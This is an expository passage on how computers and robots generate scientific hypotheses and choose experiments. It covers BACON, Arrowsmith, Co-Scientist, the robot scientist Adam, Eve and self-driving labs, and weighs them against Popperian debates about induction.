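- If two columns rise together, add a column that divides one by the other.
- If one column rises while another falls, add a column that multiplies them.

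This is enough to find Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun to the length of its year. In the table, D is the planet's average distance from the Sun in multiples of the Earth's, and P is its year in Earth years. The program starts with only these two columns.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
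| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.18 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |
| Saturn | 9.537 | 29.45 | 0.32 | 3.09 | 1.00 |

D and P rise together, so the program divides D by P. D/P falls as D rises, so the program multiplies D/P by D and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies these two and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet.

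Langley and Simon's group also used Giovanni Borelli's noisier seventeenth-century measurements of the four large moons of Jupiter, which give D³/P² values of about 58, 51, 54 and 54. BACON accepts these values as a constant only if the user has specified how much variation to ignore.

People can do this search too. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* (1990), Yulin Qin and Simon gave 14 volunteers the planetary figures without saying what they were, and four found the law. So finding the formula doesn't require Kepler's ability if you are given the right two columns. Getting the columns was harder. Astronomers measure angles in the sky, and they could turn these into distances from the Sun only by assuming that the planets go round it, which was still in dispute. Kepler had also been convinced since the 1590s that distance and period were connected, and had tried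 other formulas. By his own account, he thought of the right one in March 1618, rejected it because of an arithmetical mistake, and accepted it that May.

A later version of BACON partly answers Hempel's point about new terms. In an example with invented numbers, someone connects three batteries to three wires and measures the current each time.

| | Wire X | Wire Y | Wire Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
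| Battery A | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Battery B | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Battery C | 3 | 4.5 | 7.5 |

The table identifies each wire and battery only by name. The program assigns each wire a number, the current it carries with battery A, which is 2, 3 or 5. Dividing the other currents by these numbers always gives 2 for battery B and 1.5 for battery C, so the program assigns numbers to the batteries as well. Every current is then the wire's number times the battery's. Physicists call these quantities conductance and voltage. The program has introduced two terms that were not in its data, which Hempel's argument makes sound impossible. But each term is only a number for whatever makes one wire or battery differ from another, and nothing in the program could lead it to the idea of electrons.

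In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson of Cornell University published a program that searches much more widely, in *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*. They used it on moving devices, including a double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from another and moves chaotically. It works as follows:

1. Motion tracking records the positions of the parts, and software calculates their speeds.
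2. The program writes random formulas from these quantities, using operations such as adding, multiplying and taking sines.
3. It scores each formula against the data.
4. It keeps the best formulas, alters them at random, swaps pieces between them and scores the results, over and over.
5. It gives the user a short list that runs from simple, rough formulas to longer, more accurate ones.

Schmidt and Lipson wanted formulas whose value stays constant while the device moves, as energy does when there is no friction. Scoring the formulas was the difficult part, because some are constant for reasons unrelated to the device. For example, sin²x + cos²x equals 1 for any x. Schmidt and Lipson therefore scored each formula by how well it predicts how the measured quantities change together.

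Take a weight on a spring with position x and speed v, in units that make x² + v² equal to 1 throughout. At one moment x is 0.60 and v is 0.80. A little later x is 0.61 and v is 0.7924, so v has changed by −0.76 for each unit of change in x. If a formula f stays constant during the motion, calculus gives the rate it implies:

dv/dx = −(∂f/∂x) / (∂f/∂v)

Here ∂f/∂x is how fast f grows with x when v stays fixed, and ∂f/∂v is how fast it grows with v when x stays fixed. For f = x² + v², the implied rate is −0.60/0.80 = −0.75, close to the measured one. For f = x + v, the implied rate is −1, so that formula gets a poor score. For f = sin²x + cos²x, the numerator and denominator are both zero, so the formula implies no rate.

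The program took 30 to 40 hours of computing to find formulas for the energy of the double pendulum. When Schmidt and Lipson gave it pieces of the laws it had found for simpler devices, it took seven or eight hours. They wrote that the program had worked "without any prior knowledge about physics, kinematics, or geometry".

Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer disputed that in a 2012 comment on the paper. They argued that the scoring formula already contained physics, namely Newton's second law and Hamilton's equations, which express the laws of motion in terms of energy. For the weight on a spring, f being constant is enough to derive the test. But a double pendulum has four measured quantities, two angles and two speeds, and if f is constant, only the total of their four effects on f has to be zero. A test that compares the quantities two at a time is stricter, and Hamilton's equations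 are the reason to expect energy to pass it.

So people did give the program prior knowledge of physics. The objection is weaker against the search itself, because Hamilton's equations apply to a huge range of mechanical devices, and the program still had to find the formula for the energy of a particular double pendulum.

Later researchers have built such knowledge into their programs explicitly. Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark's AI Feynman (2020) checks whether the units on both sides of a formula match and whether the data have symmetries common in physics. It recovered all 100 formulas taken from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, while Schmidt and Lipson's software recovered 71. These were known laws with the relevant variables already chosen, as in the Kepler table.

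The physicists Elihu Abrahams and Philip Anderson objected to this line of work in a letter to *Science*. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn had distinguished normal science, in which researchers solve problems within an accepted framework, from revolutions that replace the framework. Abrahams and Anderson granted that machines might contribute to normal science, but saw "no mechanism by which they could create a Kuhnian revolution". They were right about the programs of the time, because a program that combines the columns in a table can't conclude that the table has the wrong columns. But that limit applies to one kind of hypothesis space, and doesn't settle what a program with a wider one could do. Lipson didn't claim that the program replaced scientists, and told Communications of the ACM that an expert still has to look at the equations and decide whether they are useful.

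### Connecting separate literatures

Many hypotheses in medicine are new connections between two things rather than formulas, and the evidence for them may already be published. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago with a doctorate in physics and no medical training, showed this in *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986).

In Raynaud's syndrome, the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes close up in the cold. Swanson read the research on the syndrome and, separately, the research on dietary fish oil. The two groups of researchers rarely cited each other, but their findings fitted together.

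| | Research on Raynaud's syndrome | Research on fish oil |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thickness of the blood | high in many patients | fish oil lowers it |
| Clumping of platelets, the cells that form clots | high in many patients | fish oil lowers it |
| Tendency of vessels to constrict | high in patients | fish oil lowers it |

Swanson hypothesized that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome. In 1989, Ralph DiGiacomo and colleagues tested this in a controlled trial with 32 patients, whom they cooled to trigger attacks. Among patients whose syndrome had no underlying disease, five of the 11 who took fish oil and one of the nine who took olive oil no longer had an attack when cooled after some weeks of treatment. Patients whose syndrome came from another disease did not benefit. A trial this small is weak evidence for the treatment, but the hypothesis was good enough for doctors to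 test it in patients.

Swanson found this link mostly by reading. With the neuroscientist Neil Smalheiser, Swanson then automated part of the method in a program called Arrowsmith:

1. The user names two topics, such as fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome.
2. The program collects the titles of articles on each topic from a medical database.
3. It lists the words and phrases that appear in both sets of titles.
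4. It deletes those on a list of uninformative words that Swanson and Smalheiser had compiled.
5. The user goes through the rest and reads the articles behind the promising ones.

Step 5 takes the most expertise. A program that matches words can find that "platelet" appears in both literatures, but not that patients' platelets clump too much and that fish oil reduces the clumping. If fish oil had increased clumping, the list would have looked the same, and the right hypothesis would have been that patients should avoid it. Even when both links are correct, the conclusion drawn from them may be wrong. For example, fish oil's effect on the blood could be too small to keep a patient's fingers warm.

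### Language models and Co-Scientist

Language models can read whole sentences, so they don't have the trouble with direction that matching words does. Google's Co-Scientist is the best-tested attempt to use them for forming hypotheses. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe a set of "agents", which are copies of the language model Gemini with different instructions. Given a goal in ordinary English, the agents repeat a cycle:

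1. **Generate.** One agent searches the literature and drafts hypotheses, partly by simulating a debate between scientists.
2. **Criticise.** Another agent checks whether each hypothesis is plausible, new and testable, using web search.
3. **Rank.** A third agent holds a tournament in which it compares hypotheses in pairs.
4. **Evolve.** Other agents rewrite the leading hypotheses, and feed back what tends to make a hypothesis win or lose.

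The scientist can add constraints, suggest ideas or comment on drafts at any point.

The tournament uses Elo ratings, which chess players use. If hypothesis A has rating R_A and hypothesis B has R_B, the system expects A to win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A hypothesis rated 1,400 should beat one rated 1,200 about 76% of the time. If it wins, its rating goes up a little, and if it loses, its rating drops about three times as much.

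Gottweis and colleagues ran Co-Scientist on 203 research goals and found that the ratings kept rising the longer it worked. But Gemini judges the tournament, so a rising rating shows that the system is getting better at producing hypotheses Gemini prefers. In a small comparison, biomedical experts ranked the output of Co-Scientist and three ordinary language models on 11 goals the experts had written. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36 on a scale from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), but random ranking would average 2.5, so the experts barely preferred it. They scored its hypotheses 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact.

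When the researchers switched parts of the system off, they found that the critic relied heavily on web search. Without it, the system proposed hypotheses that seemed new but were implausible. Such hypotheses are easy to produce, since an idea may be unpublished because it is obviously wrong to people in the field.

Laboratory tests are better evidence than ratings, and the team arranged several. Most concerned acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer.

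| Question | What people supplied | What the system proposed | Laboratory result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which approved drugs might treat this leukaemia? | a list of 2,300 drugs; oncologists chose five of the 30 top candidates | 30 ranked candidates | three of the five slowed or killed leukaemia cells |
| Which drugs that nobody has tried might treat it? | experts reviewed the list and chose three | a ranked list, without expert advice | one of the three worked, on some cells |
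| Which drugs might work better together? | the disease and the cells | seven combinations | mostly better together in one type of cell, mixed in another |
| Which proteins drive scarring of the liver? | the type of mechanism to look at | three targets | drugs against two of them reduced scarring |
| How does one piece of DNA spread among many species of bacteria? | a question whose answer they already knew | several ranked hypotheses | the top one matched their unpublished result |

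KIRA6 was the drug that worked in the second test. Gottweis and colleagues measured the concentration that halves the survival of four types of leukaemia cell, and of comparison cells that were not from this leukaemia. For the comparison cells it was 180 nanomolar. For one leukaemia type it was 10, so some dose might kill the cancer and spare other cells. But for two other types it was 870 and 1,750, so KIRA6 would harm the comparison cells first. For the fourth type it was 144, only slightly below the comparison.

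Binimetinib, a drug from the first test, was effective at 2 nanomolar in most of the leukaemia cells. It was less new than KIRA6 because doctors had already tried it, with limited success, on patients whose leukaemia had returned. The system's contribution was to propose using it earlier in treatment.

Four of the eight single drugs had some effect. But the team did not test drugs that oncologists had picked unaided, or drugs drawn at random from the list, so nobody knows how many of those would have worked. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) therefore concludes only that the system produced candidates that got laboratory support "in expert-guided settings".

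The liver study did compare the system's suggestions with a researcher's. In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) asked Co-Scientist how epigenomic changes contribute to liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue after long-term damage. Epigenomic changes are chemical changes to DNA and its packaging that switch genes on or off without altering the genetic sequence. Co-Scientist suggested three types of protein to target. Gary Peltz, one of the researchers, read the literature and chose two others. The team then tested drugs against all five on tiny pieces of liver tissue grown in the laboratory. Drugs against two of Co-Scientist's three targets reduced scarring without poisoning the cells, but neither of the drugs for Peltz's targets did.

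Five targets are too few to show that the system is better than Peltz. If two of the five work and chance alone determines which two, there is a 30% chance that both are on the system's list of three. The novelty of the system's choices is also in doubt. In Kowatek's *Can Google’s new research assistant AI give scientists ‘superpowers’?*, Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics objects that all the drugs were already well established as treatments for scarring. But Peltz's choices also had published support, since drugs against one of his targets had reduced scarring in mice. The system and Peltz were both choosing among ideas in the literature, and this time the system chose better.

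The bacterial question came from José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London, who study pieces of DNA that travel between bacteria inside a protein shell, often carrying genes for antibiotic resistance. The shell needs a tail to attach to a new bacterium, but the DNA has no genes for one, so it uses the tail of a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. The researchers wanted to know how the same DNA could turn up in so many species. After years of experiments, they had found that the shells can take tails from many phages, and that these tails fit different bacteria. They had not yet published this when they put the question to Co-Scientist, and its top hypothesis two days later was the same explanation.

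Penadés explains in Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* that the team deliberately chose questions they had already explored, which let them check the answer at once. But the system had access to a paper the team had published in 2023 on how this kind of DNA takes phage tails. The team then thought that the DNA could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell, and later discovered that it also picks up loose tails outside the cell. The system may simply have failed to account for the assumed limit that had held the researchers back. Penadés has said that everything it needed had already been published in separate pieces, and that it put them together.

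That makes this a discovery of Swanson's kind. It is still useful, since the specialists who wrote one of the pieces had needed experiments to reach it. But in this test the question came from people who had spent years on the problem and had noticed that the spread of this DNA was puzzling and worth explaining. Gottweis and colleagues also point out that the system relies on open-access papers and has little access to failed experiments, because researchers seldom publish them. It can therefore propose something that a laboratory has already tried without success.

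According to Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the teams behind Co-Scientist and Robin, a similar system, both intend for a scientist always to be involved.

Mathematics in 2026 provides a cleaner test of whether a machine can originate an idea, because a program called a proof checker can verify a proof, whereas no program can certify a hypothesis in biology this way. One example is 3-SAT, the problem of finding yes-or-no values for many variables that satisfy a long list of conditions, each mentioning three variables. Computer scientists had long assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that every method for solving 3-SAT takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Anthropic's "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT" (October 2026) refutes this with a faster method, and reports that an internal version of the company's Claude model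 found the core algorithm with no human input. OpenAI's models refuted the hypothesis in the same month. Lance Fortnow's "The Exponential Time Refutation" (October 2026) reports that OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The models were not repeating the consensus in the literature, which favored the hypothesis, so these results are strong evidence against the claim that originating an idea needs a human imagination. They are weak evidence about the rest of the loop, since people had posed the problem long before and a proof needs no experiments.

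### Is there an induction machine?

Biologists argued about this in the journal *BioEssays* in the early 2000s, when they had begun to read whole genomes and had far more data than explanations. John Allen, a biochemist at Lund University in Sweden, objected to the growing hope that computers would turn the data into knowledge without anyone forming a hypothesis. In a summary included in Mann and Kell's *Data Mining and Fishing Trips in the Empirical Sciences*, Allen agreed with Popper that no purely logical process can turn observation into understanding. His 2001 article concluded that "There is no induction machine" and that looking for one would waste resources.

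Gillies (2001) replied in *Popper and computer induction* as someone who had once agreed with Popper. As a graduate student in Popper's department in the 1960s, Gillies heard Popper say in a lecture that people who claim there is induction "do not know what they are talking about", and accepted this for many years. Gillies changed position because programs such as GOLEM had produced laws that nobody had guessed beforehand.

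Allen responded with "Hypothesis, induction and background knowledge. Data do not speak for themselves". GOLEM illustrates the title's point, since it could do nothing with its protein structures until people had added a table of chemical properties, but Gillies could accept this. No induction machine exists if the term means a program that works from data alone, for reasons the no-free-lunch theorem explains, but GOLEM is one if the program may also use background knowledge. Most of the disagreement is therefore about what "induction machine" means. The practical disagreement is over Allen's warning about wasted resources. Events since then have favoured Gillies, as programs that learn from data have led to an insecticide and to millions of protein structures.

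Kell and Oliver (2004), in *Here is the evidence, now what is the hypothesis?*, thought both sides had posed a false choice. They described science as a cycle in which researchers go from ideas to data by testing hypotheses, and from data to ideas by looking for patterns. They objected to reviewers who reject a research proposal as a "fishing expedition" because it tests no hypothesis. Their best evidence was a yeast chromosome that Stephen Oliver set out to sequence with no prediction except to "expect the unexpected". It turned out to have about five times as many genes as geneticists had found by testing hypotheses. Kell and Oliver thought geneticists had looked for yes-or-no effects, such as whether a colony grows, and so missed genes whose loss only changes the amount of something.

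This strongly supports collecting data without a specific hypothesis, but it gives weaker support to the idea that a procedure can produce hypotheses from data, as another of their examples shows. Erwin Chargaff measured the four bases of DNA in many species and found that the amounts of A and T were always about equal, as were the amounts of G and C. He called these regularities "striking, but perhaps meaningless". They became an important clue only when James Watson and Francis Crick were trying to work out the structure of the molecule, and the pairing of A with T and G with C explained them. A program could easily have found the regularity in Chargaff's table, but forming the hypothesis that explained it required knowledge of chemistry that was not in the table.

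Kell and Oliver also call Kepler's third law the classic case of induction and say that Kepler wasn't testing a hypothesis. His earlier attempts to connect distance and period make that doubtful, and the description fits BACON much better.

Miller replies that a program's rules are themselves guesses and so don't undermine Popper's view. Miller's reason is that general ideas can't come directly from experience, because any experience is like countless others in countless respects and contains nothing to show which respect to generalise. Miller grants that learning machines may be impressive engineering but denies that they have any significance for scientific method.

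As a point about justification, this seems right. Nothing guarantees that nature fits BACON's rule about dividing one column by another, and its formulas need testing like anyone else's. But Miller also describes conjectures as "not generated by any cognizable procedure", and as a claim about where they come from, this is false of BACON, whose every step a reader can follow. Miller could reply that the people who wrote the rules made the real conjecture, but that conjecture was only the very general one that simple ratios and products are worth trying. A procedure still produced the specific law about planets. For deciding whether each new hypothesis requires a scientist, that matters more than the fact that the hypothesis might be wrong.

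Nielson and Elton (2021), in *Induction, Popper, and machine learning*, defend Popper in a way much friendlier to machines. They argue that nearly all artificial intelligence works by variation and selection, producing candidate solutions, measuring how good they are and keeping the better ones. Like Buchholz and Raidl, they see the training of a neural network as Popper's conjecture and refutation on a small scale, and they hold that induction in Bacon's sense doesn't exist. They accept only statistical induction, which gives useful predictions but not explanations and works only for the population sampled. For example, a careful sample of European swans in the sixteenth century would have missed the black swans in Australia.

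Their definition is so broad that it is hard to think of a program it excludes. They count any way of producing candidates as conjecture, including one guided by rules that narrow the search, so both BACON and a program that guesses at random qualify. If conjecture is only the production of candidates for testing, nothing in Popper's account of science rules out machines making conjectures, a conclusion that earlier Popperians resisted. Co-Scientist's cycle of generating, criticising and selecting is close to a direct implementation of that account.

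## Choosing experiments and collecting data

A program can produce a hypothesis in seconds, but testing one can take days and use up expensive chemicals. When Co-Scientist ranked 30 drugs for leukaemia, oncologists chose the five to test. In active learning, the program chooses what to test. It learns a model from the data it has, works out which new measurement would improve the model most, adds the result to its data and starts again. The chemist who picked a compound that would halve the remaining cut-offs was using one of the simplest rules for choosing.

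Murphy, in *What is Automated Science?*, compares active learning to the game Battleship. Suppose no single drug blocks a symptom, so researchers look for a pair that does. With 100 drugs there are 4,950 pairs, and testing one pair is like firing at one square. A good player uses early hits and misses to guess where the ships are, and saves later shots for squares where the result is still hard to predict instead of firing at every square.

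### Expected information

Suppose biologists delete a gene from a yeast strain, and the strain stops growing. They know that the gene's enzyme carries out one of the eight reactions in a chain that produces an amino acid the cell needs. They have no reason to favour any one reaction, so they have eight equally likely hypotheses.

The biologists can add the product of any reaction to the yeast's food. Adding product 4 lets the cells skip the first four reactions, so the strain will grow only if the missing reaction is one of those four. Either result leaves four hypotheses. Adding product 2 if the strain grew, or product 6 if it didn't, leaves two, and a third test leaves one.

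A less careful biologist might add product 1, then product 2, and so on until the strain grows. This takes one test if the first reaction is missing and seven if the seventh or eighth is, for an average of (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 7) / 8 = 4.375 tests. The gap widens quickly as the number of hypotheses grows. With 1,000 hypotheses, halving takes about 10 tests and testing them one by one takes about 500.

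To compare experiments that split the hypotheses less neatly, a program needs a score. Sverchkov and Craven (2017), in *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design*, describe one that Trey Ideker and colleagues used for networks of genes. If n hypotheses remain, and n_x of them predict outcome x, the score of experiment e is

H(e) = −∑ (n_x / n) log₂ (n_x / n)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes. This is the entropy formula from Williamson's account of belief, applied here to the predictions. Product 4 splits the hypotheses four to four and scores 1. Product 1 splits them one to seven and scores 0.54. An experiment for which every hypothesis predicts the same result scores 0. If all eight hypotheses predicted different results, the score would be 3 and a single experiment would settle the matter. This is one reason to measure thousands of genes at once instead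 of only recording whether a colony grows.

Entropy is the most common score for choosing experiments, but it isn't always the best. Nir Atias and colleagues instead chose the experiment on which two of the best-fitting models disagreed most, and this worked better than entropy on two models of signalling in human cells.

### Expected cost

Counting tests makes sense only if they all cost about the same. Bryant, Muggleton and colleagues, in *Combining Inductive Logic Programming, Active Learning and Robotics*, wrote down the quantity that a thrifty scientist should minimise, and the first robot scientist used it. Let H be the hypotheses that remain and T the experiments still available. The lowest expected cost of getting down to one hypothesis is

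EC(H, T) = min [ C(t) + p(t) · EC(H₊, T − t) + (1 − p(t)) · EC(H₋, T − t) ]

where the minimum is over every experiment t in T. C(t) is the price of the experiment, and p(t) is the probability of a positive result, which is the sum of the probabilities of the hypotheses that predict one. H₊ contains those hypotheses and H₋ contains the rest. When only one hypothesis remains, the cost is zero.

Suppose product 4 costs £100 and each of the others costs £10.

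| Strategy | Average number of tests | Average cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always split the hypotheses in half | 3 | £120 |
| Add the cheap products in order, and product 4 only if necessary | 4.125 | £63.75 |
| Minimise expected cost | 3.125 | £53.75 |

The last strategy begins with product 3, which splits the hypotheses three to five. It uses product 4 only when reactions 4 and 5 are the only candidates left, which happens a quarter of the time. It takes slightly more tests than halving but costs less than half as much.

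A person can work this out for eight hypotheses, but the number of possible sequences of experiments soon becomes too large for any computer to check. Bryant and colleagues therefore used an approximation:

EC(H, T) ≈ min [ C(t) + C̄ · ( p(t) · J(H₊) + (1 − p(t)) · J(H₋) ) ]

J(H) = −∑ p(h) ⌊log₂ p(h)⌋

C̄ is the average price of the other experiments, and J is an estimate of how many more of them the program will need. The estimate is based on Claude Shannon's theory of codes, in which a message with probability 1/4 needs two binary digits and one with probability 1/8 needs three. Each yes-or-no experiment corresponds to one binary digit. The half-brackets round the logarithm so that J is calculated from whole numbers of experiments.

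In the example, if the probabilities within each group are rescaled to add up to 1, the estimate for product 4 is 100 + 10 × 2 = £120. For product 3 it is 10 + 25 × (3/8 × 2 + 5/8 × 3), or about £76. Product 2 has the lowest estimate, £72.50, because of the rounding. It is not quite the best product to start with, but the best plan that starts with it costs £55 on average, only £1.25 more than the true minimum.

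### The first robot scientist

In 2004 Ross King's group connected this method to a laboratory robot to make the first robot scientist, a system that repeatedly forms hypotheses, runs physical experiments to test them and interprets the results. *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (King, Whelan and colleagues, 2004) describes a test in which the system had to find out what particular yeast genes do. Yeast has about 6,000 genes, and biologists can obtain strains that each lack one of them. The genes in the test help to make three amino acids, and biologists already knew their functions, so the group could check the system's answers.

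The robot relied on a logical model that people had built. *The Robot Scientist Project* (King, Young and colleagues, 2005) describes it as a program of about ten reactions, written as statements about genes, enzymes and the chemicals they convert. It predicts that a strain will grow if and only if a path of working reactions leads from its food to all three amino acids. The researchers adjusted the model until it fitted both the known biochemistry and their own growth experiments. They then had the robot reconstruct the part that matches genes to enzymes.

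Every hypothesis had the same form as "this gene codes for the enzyme that turns chorismate into prephenate". *Refining Metabolic Network Models in the Robot Scientist Project* (Craven, 2009) gives the results for the gene that does this. The strain without the gene fails to grow on plain food or with added chorismate, but it grows with added prephenate. It also fails to grow with phenylpyruvate, a chemical further along the path, because the cell can turn that into only one of the two amino acids it is missing.

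People had also narrowed the choice of experiments. Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments* reports that the pathway has 16 genes, but deleting one stopped growth in only eight cases. Of the pathway's 22 chemicals, nine were available. The robot could add one or two at a time, which gives 45 combinations for each gene and 360 experiments across the eight genes. Running them all would have taken more than 180 days. Simulations suggested that five rounds, or about ten days, would be enough for most of the genes, so the group stopped after five.

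In each round the software chose the experiments, and the robot mixed food and yeast in small wells and measured how much the yeast had grown. A technician still moved the trays in and out of the incubator. The group stressed that no human thinking went into designing the experiments or interpreting the results.

King and colleagues compared this strategy with two simpler ones. Always choosing the cheapest remaining experiment cost three times as much, and choosing at random cost 100 times as much. They also gave the task to nine graduate students in computer science and biology. The robot needed about as many rounds as the best of them to reach a given accuracy.

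The 100-fold saving is less impressive than it sounds, because a technician with a price list could have avoided most of the cost of random experiments without any theory of experimental design. The cheapest chemical had a relative price of 10, the second most expensive 633, and the most expensive, phosphoenolpyruvate, 9,375. One in five of the 45 possible pairs contains phosphoenolpyruvate. If the price of a pair is the sum of its parts, that chemical accounts for almost 90% of the average cost of a random experiment.

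The threefold saving is better evidence that the method chose well, because the cheapest-first rule already avoids expensive chemicals. But the saving may not hold everywhere. In a 2001 computer simulation of the same task, Bryant and colleagues found that the cheapest-first rule cost less in total than their method. It was slower, though, taking 10 days to reach 80% accuracy, compared with six for random choice and four for their method.

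The comparison with students also has limits. King told reporters at the time that the problems were "relatively simple", according to Scientific American's *Robot Scientist As Effective As Humans At Lab Work*. They were simple partly because people had already put the right answer among the hypotheses the robot could consider. For five of the eight genes, even perfect reasoning would have left two to four candidate answers, because nobody could supply the chemicals needed to tell them apart.

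The experiment showed that a machine could choose informative experiments, carry most of them out and learn from the results. Aberystwyth University's *Supporting Online Material* reports that Adam, a fully automated successor, later repeated the task with slightly better results. *Boolean Matrix Logic Programming for Active Learning of Gene Functions* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach to much larger network models that cover the metabolism of a whole organism.

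### Errors, batches and missing hypotheses

The halving strategy assumes that every result is correct. The 2004 robot misjudged whether yeast had grown about 25% of the time, mostly because its room wasn't sterile and yeast spread between plates. A program that relied on three such results in a row would reach the right hypothesis only 42% of the time. Taking the majority of three readings at each step raises this to 60% but triples the number of tests, so a more accurate instrument can save more experiments than a better algorithm.

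Automated measurement also removes the error that occurs when researchers see what they expect to see, which repetition can't fix. *Automating the Practice of Science* (Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of newborn chicks that seemed able to learn statistical patterns. The evidence for this ability disappeared when researchers automated the data collection.

Yeast takes a day or more to grow, so running one experiment at a time is also wasteful. Running several together changes which ones are best. Suppose the biologists with the eight reactions can run three tests at once. The tests that score highest separately are those for products 3, 4 and 5, but three-quarters of the time they leave three hypotheses. Testing products 2, 4 and 6 always leaves two. Sverchkov and Craven describe a simulation by Ewa Szczurek and colleagues in which scoring experiments as a set was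 much more efficient than choosing the best individual ones. Finishing in a single round would require all seven tests, so the biologists can save time only by spending more money on tests.

A harder problem arises when the true hypothesis isn't on the list, because all the scores above measure how well an experiment separates the hypotheses the program already has. The heavy compound that exposed the aphid program's mistake would have scored zero. Musslick and colleagues point to simulations in which choosing experiments at random worked better than choosing them by theory, and they attribute such failures to wrong assumptions or a wrongly specified model. It therefore makes sense to spend part of the budget on experiments chosen without using the current hypotheses, though nobody can calculate how much without knowing how wrong those hypotheses are.

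Murphy's group in Pittsburgh studied how drugs change the location of proteins inside mammalian cells. Their program started with almost no knowledge of the biology, and even the set of possible outcomes was unknown. Robots added a drug to cells and photographed them, and the program chose the next experiments where its predictions were least certain. After 29% of the possible experiments, its model was 92% accurate. The yeast robot used far more prior knowledge, but it also produced more definite answers, namely that a particular gene makes a particular enzyme.

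### Searching for the best result

Many laboratories want to find the best catalyst or the strongest drug, and care much less about modelling all the bad ones accurately. The usual method is Bayesian optimisation. A program fits a model to the results so far and uses it to predict the result for each untried option, along with a measure of uncertainty. The program then combines the prediction and the uncertainty to choose which option to try next. In this invented example, it adds them.

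| Compound | Predicted activity | Uncertainty | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 70 | 3 | 73 |
| B | 60 | 18 | 78 |
| C | 30 | 25 | 55 |

A program designed only to reduce its uncertainty would test C. One that always picked the compound with the best prediction would test A, and would probably learn little. Bayesian optimisation tests B, which has a good chance of beating A. If B performs badly, the model lowers its predictions for similar compounds, and the search moves elsewhere. People still have to decide how much weight to give uncertainty. With too little, the search can get stuck on the first decent option, and with too much, the program wastes experiments on poor ones.

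A self-driving laboratory combines an algorithm of this kind with automated equipment, usually to pursue a goal that people have set. *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories* (Tobias and Wahab, 2025) describes a mobile robot that operates the instruments in an ordinary chemistry laboratory. Guided by a Bayesian search that used no chemical theory, the robot ran 688 experiments in eight days and found better catalysts for producing hydrogen from water.

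### Eve

Eve, a robot that King's group built for finding drugs, is an early example. Companies normally screen a library by testing every compound in it. Williams, Bilsland and colleagues (2015), in *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs*, designed Eve to do better in the following way:

1. Eve tests a randomly chosen part of the library.
2. It repeats the promising tests at several doses, to weed out false alarms.
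3. It fits a formula that predicts a compound's activity from the short chains of atoms in its structure.
4. It picks a batch of untested compounds with high predicted activity and high uncertainty, tests them and refits the formula.

People designed the test that measured success. Malaria parasites and humans both need the enzyme dihydrofolate reductase, and the drugs in the GOLEM work blocked the bacterial version of it. The researchers replaced the yeast gene for this enzyme with the parasite's version in some strains and the human version in another. A good compound stops the strains with the parasite gene from growing but spares the strain with the human gene. Building such a test for each new target took about a month of one person's work and cost $15,000.

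The group tried the full cycle on a library of about 14,400 compounds. They started from results for 4,800 and ran three rounds of 96 compounds that the program had chosen. They then simulated thousands of cycles using results they already had for the whole library, and weighed the money saved on tests against the value of any good compounds missed. In the example they show, for a malaria enzyme, testing between a third and a half of the library cost the least. The savings would grow with the library's size.

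Eve's best-known result in the 2015 paper came from ordinary screening of about 1,600 existing drugs, a library that the group thought too small for intelligent selection. Eve found that TNP-470, a compound researchers had studied as a cancer drug, blocked the enzyme of one malaria parasite at less than a thousandth of the concentration needed to block the human one. So there is good evidence from simulation that Eve's algorithm saves money, but the TNP-470 result is due mostly to Eve's hardware and yeast tests.

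### A self-driving laboratory of 2025

In 2025 Nilmani Singh, Huimin Zhao and colleagues at the University of Illinois described a much more capable system in *A generalized platform for artificial intelligence-powered autonomous enzyme engineering*. The system improves enzymes by changing their amino acids. A protein of 230 amino acids has 4,370 variants with one substitution and about 9.5 million with two.

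Unlike Eve, which had to begin with a random sample, this platform chooses its first variants using a language model trained on protein sequences and a model of how positions in related proteins vary. Together, these predict which substitutions are likely to leave the enzyme working. Robots then build the DNA, put it into bacteria and measure the enzymes the bacteria make. The measurements train another model, which proposes the variants for the next round.

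The group used the platform to improve two enzymes. They wanted the first, which releases phosphate from plant material, to work better at neutral pH, and the best variant was 26 times as active there as the original. For the second, a plant enzyme, they improved one activity 16-fold and its preference for the desired starting material 90-fold. Each project took four rounds over four weeks and used fewer than 500 variants.

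Singh and colleagues wrote that the platform eliminates the need for human judgement and domain expertise, and requires only a protein sequence and a way to measure success. This fairly describes what a user has to do during the four weeks, but someone had to know that the enzyme was worth improving and devise a measurement that robots could make hundreds of times. The first round also drew on protein sequences that biologists had collected over decades. The improvements are relative to the original enzymes, so they don't show whether a skilled protein engineer would have done better with the same number of variants.

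### What people still fix

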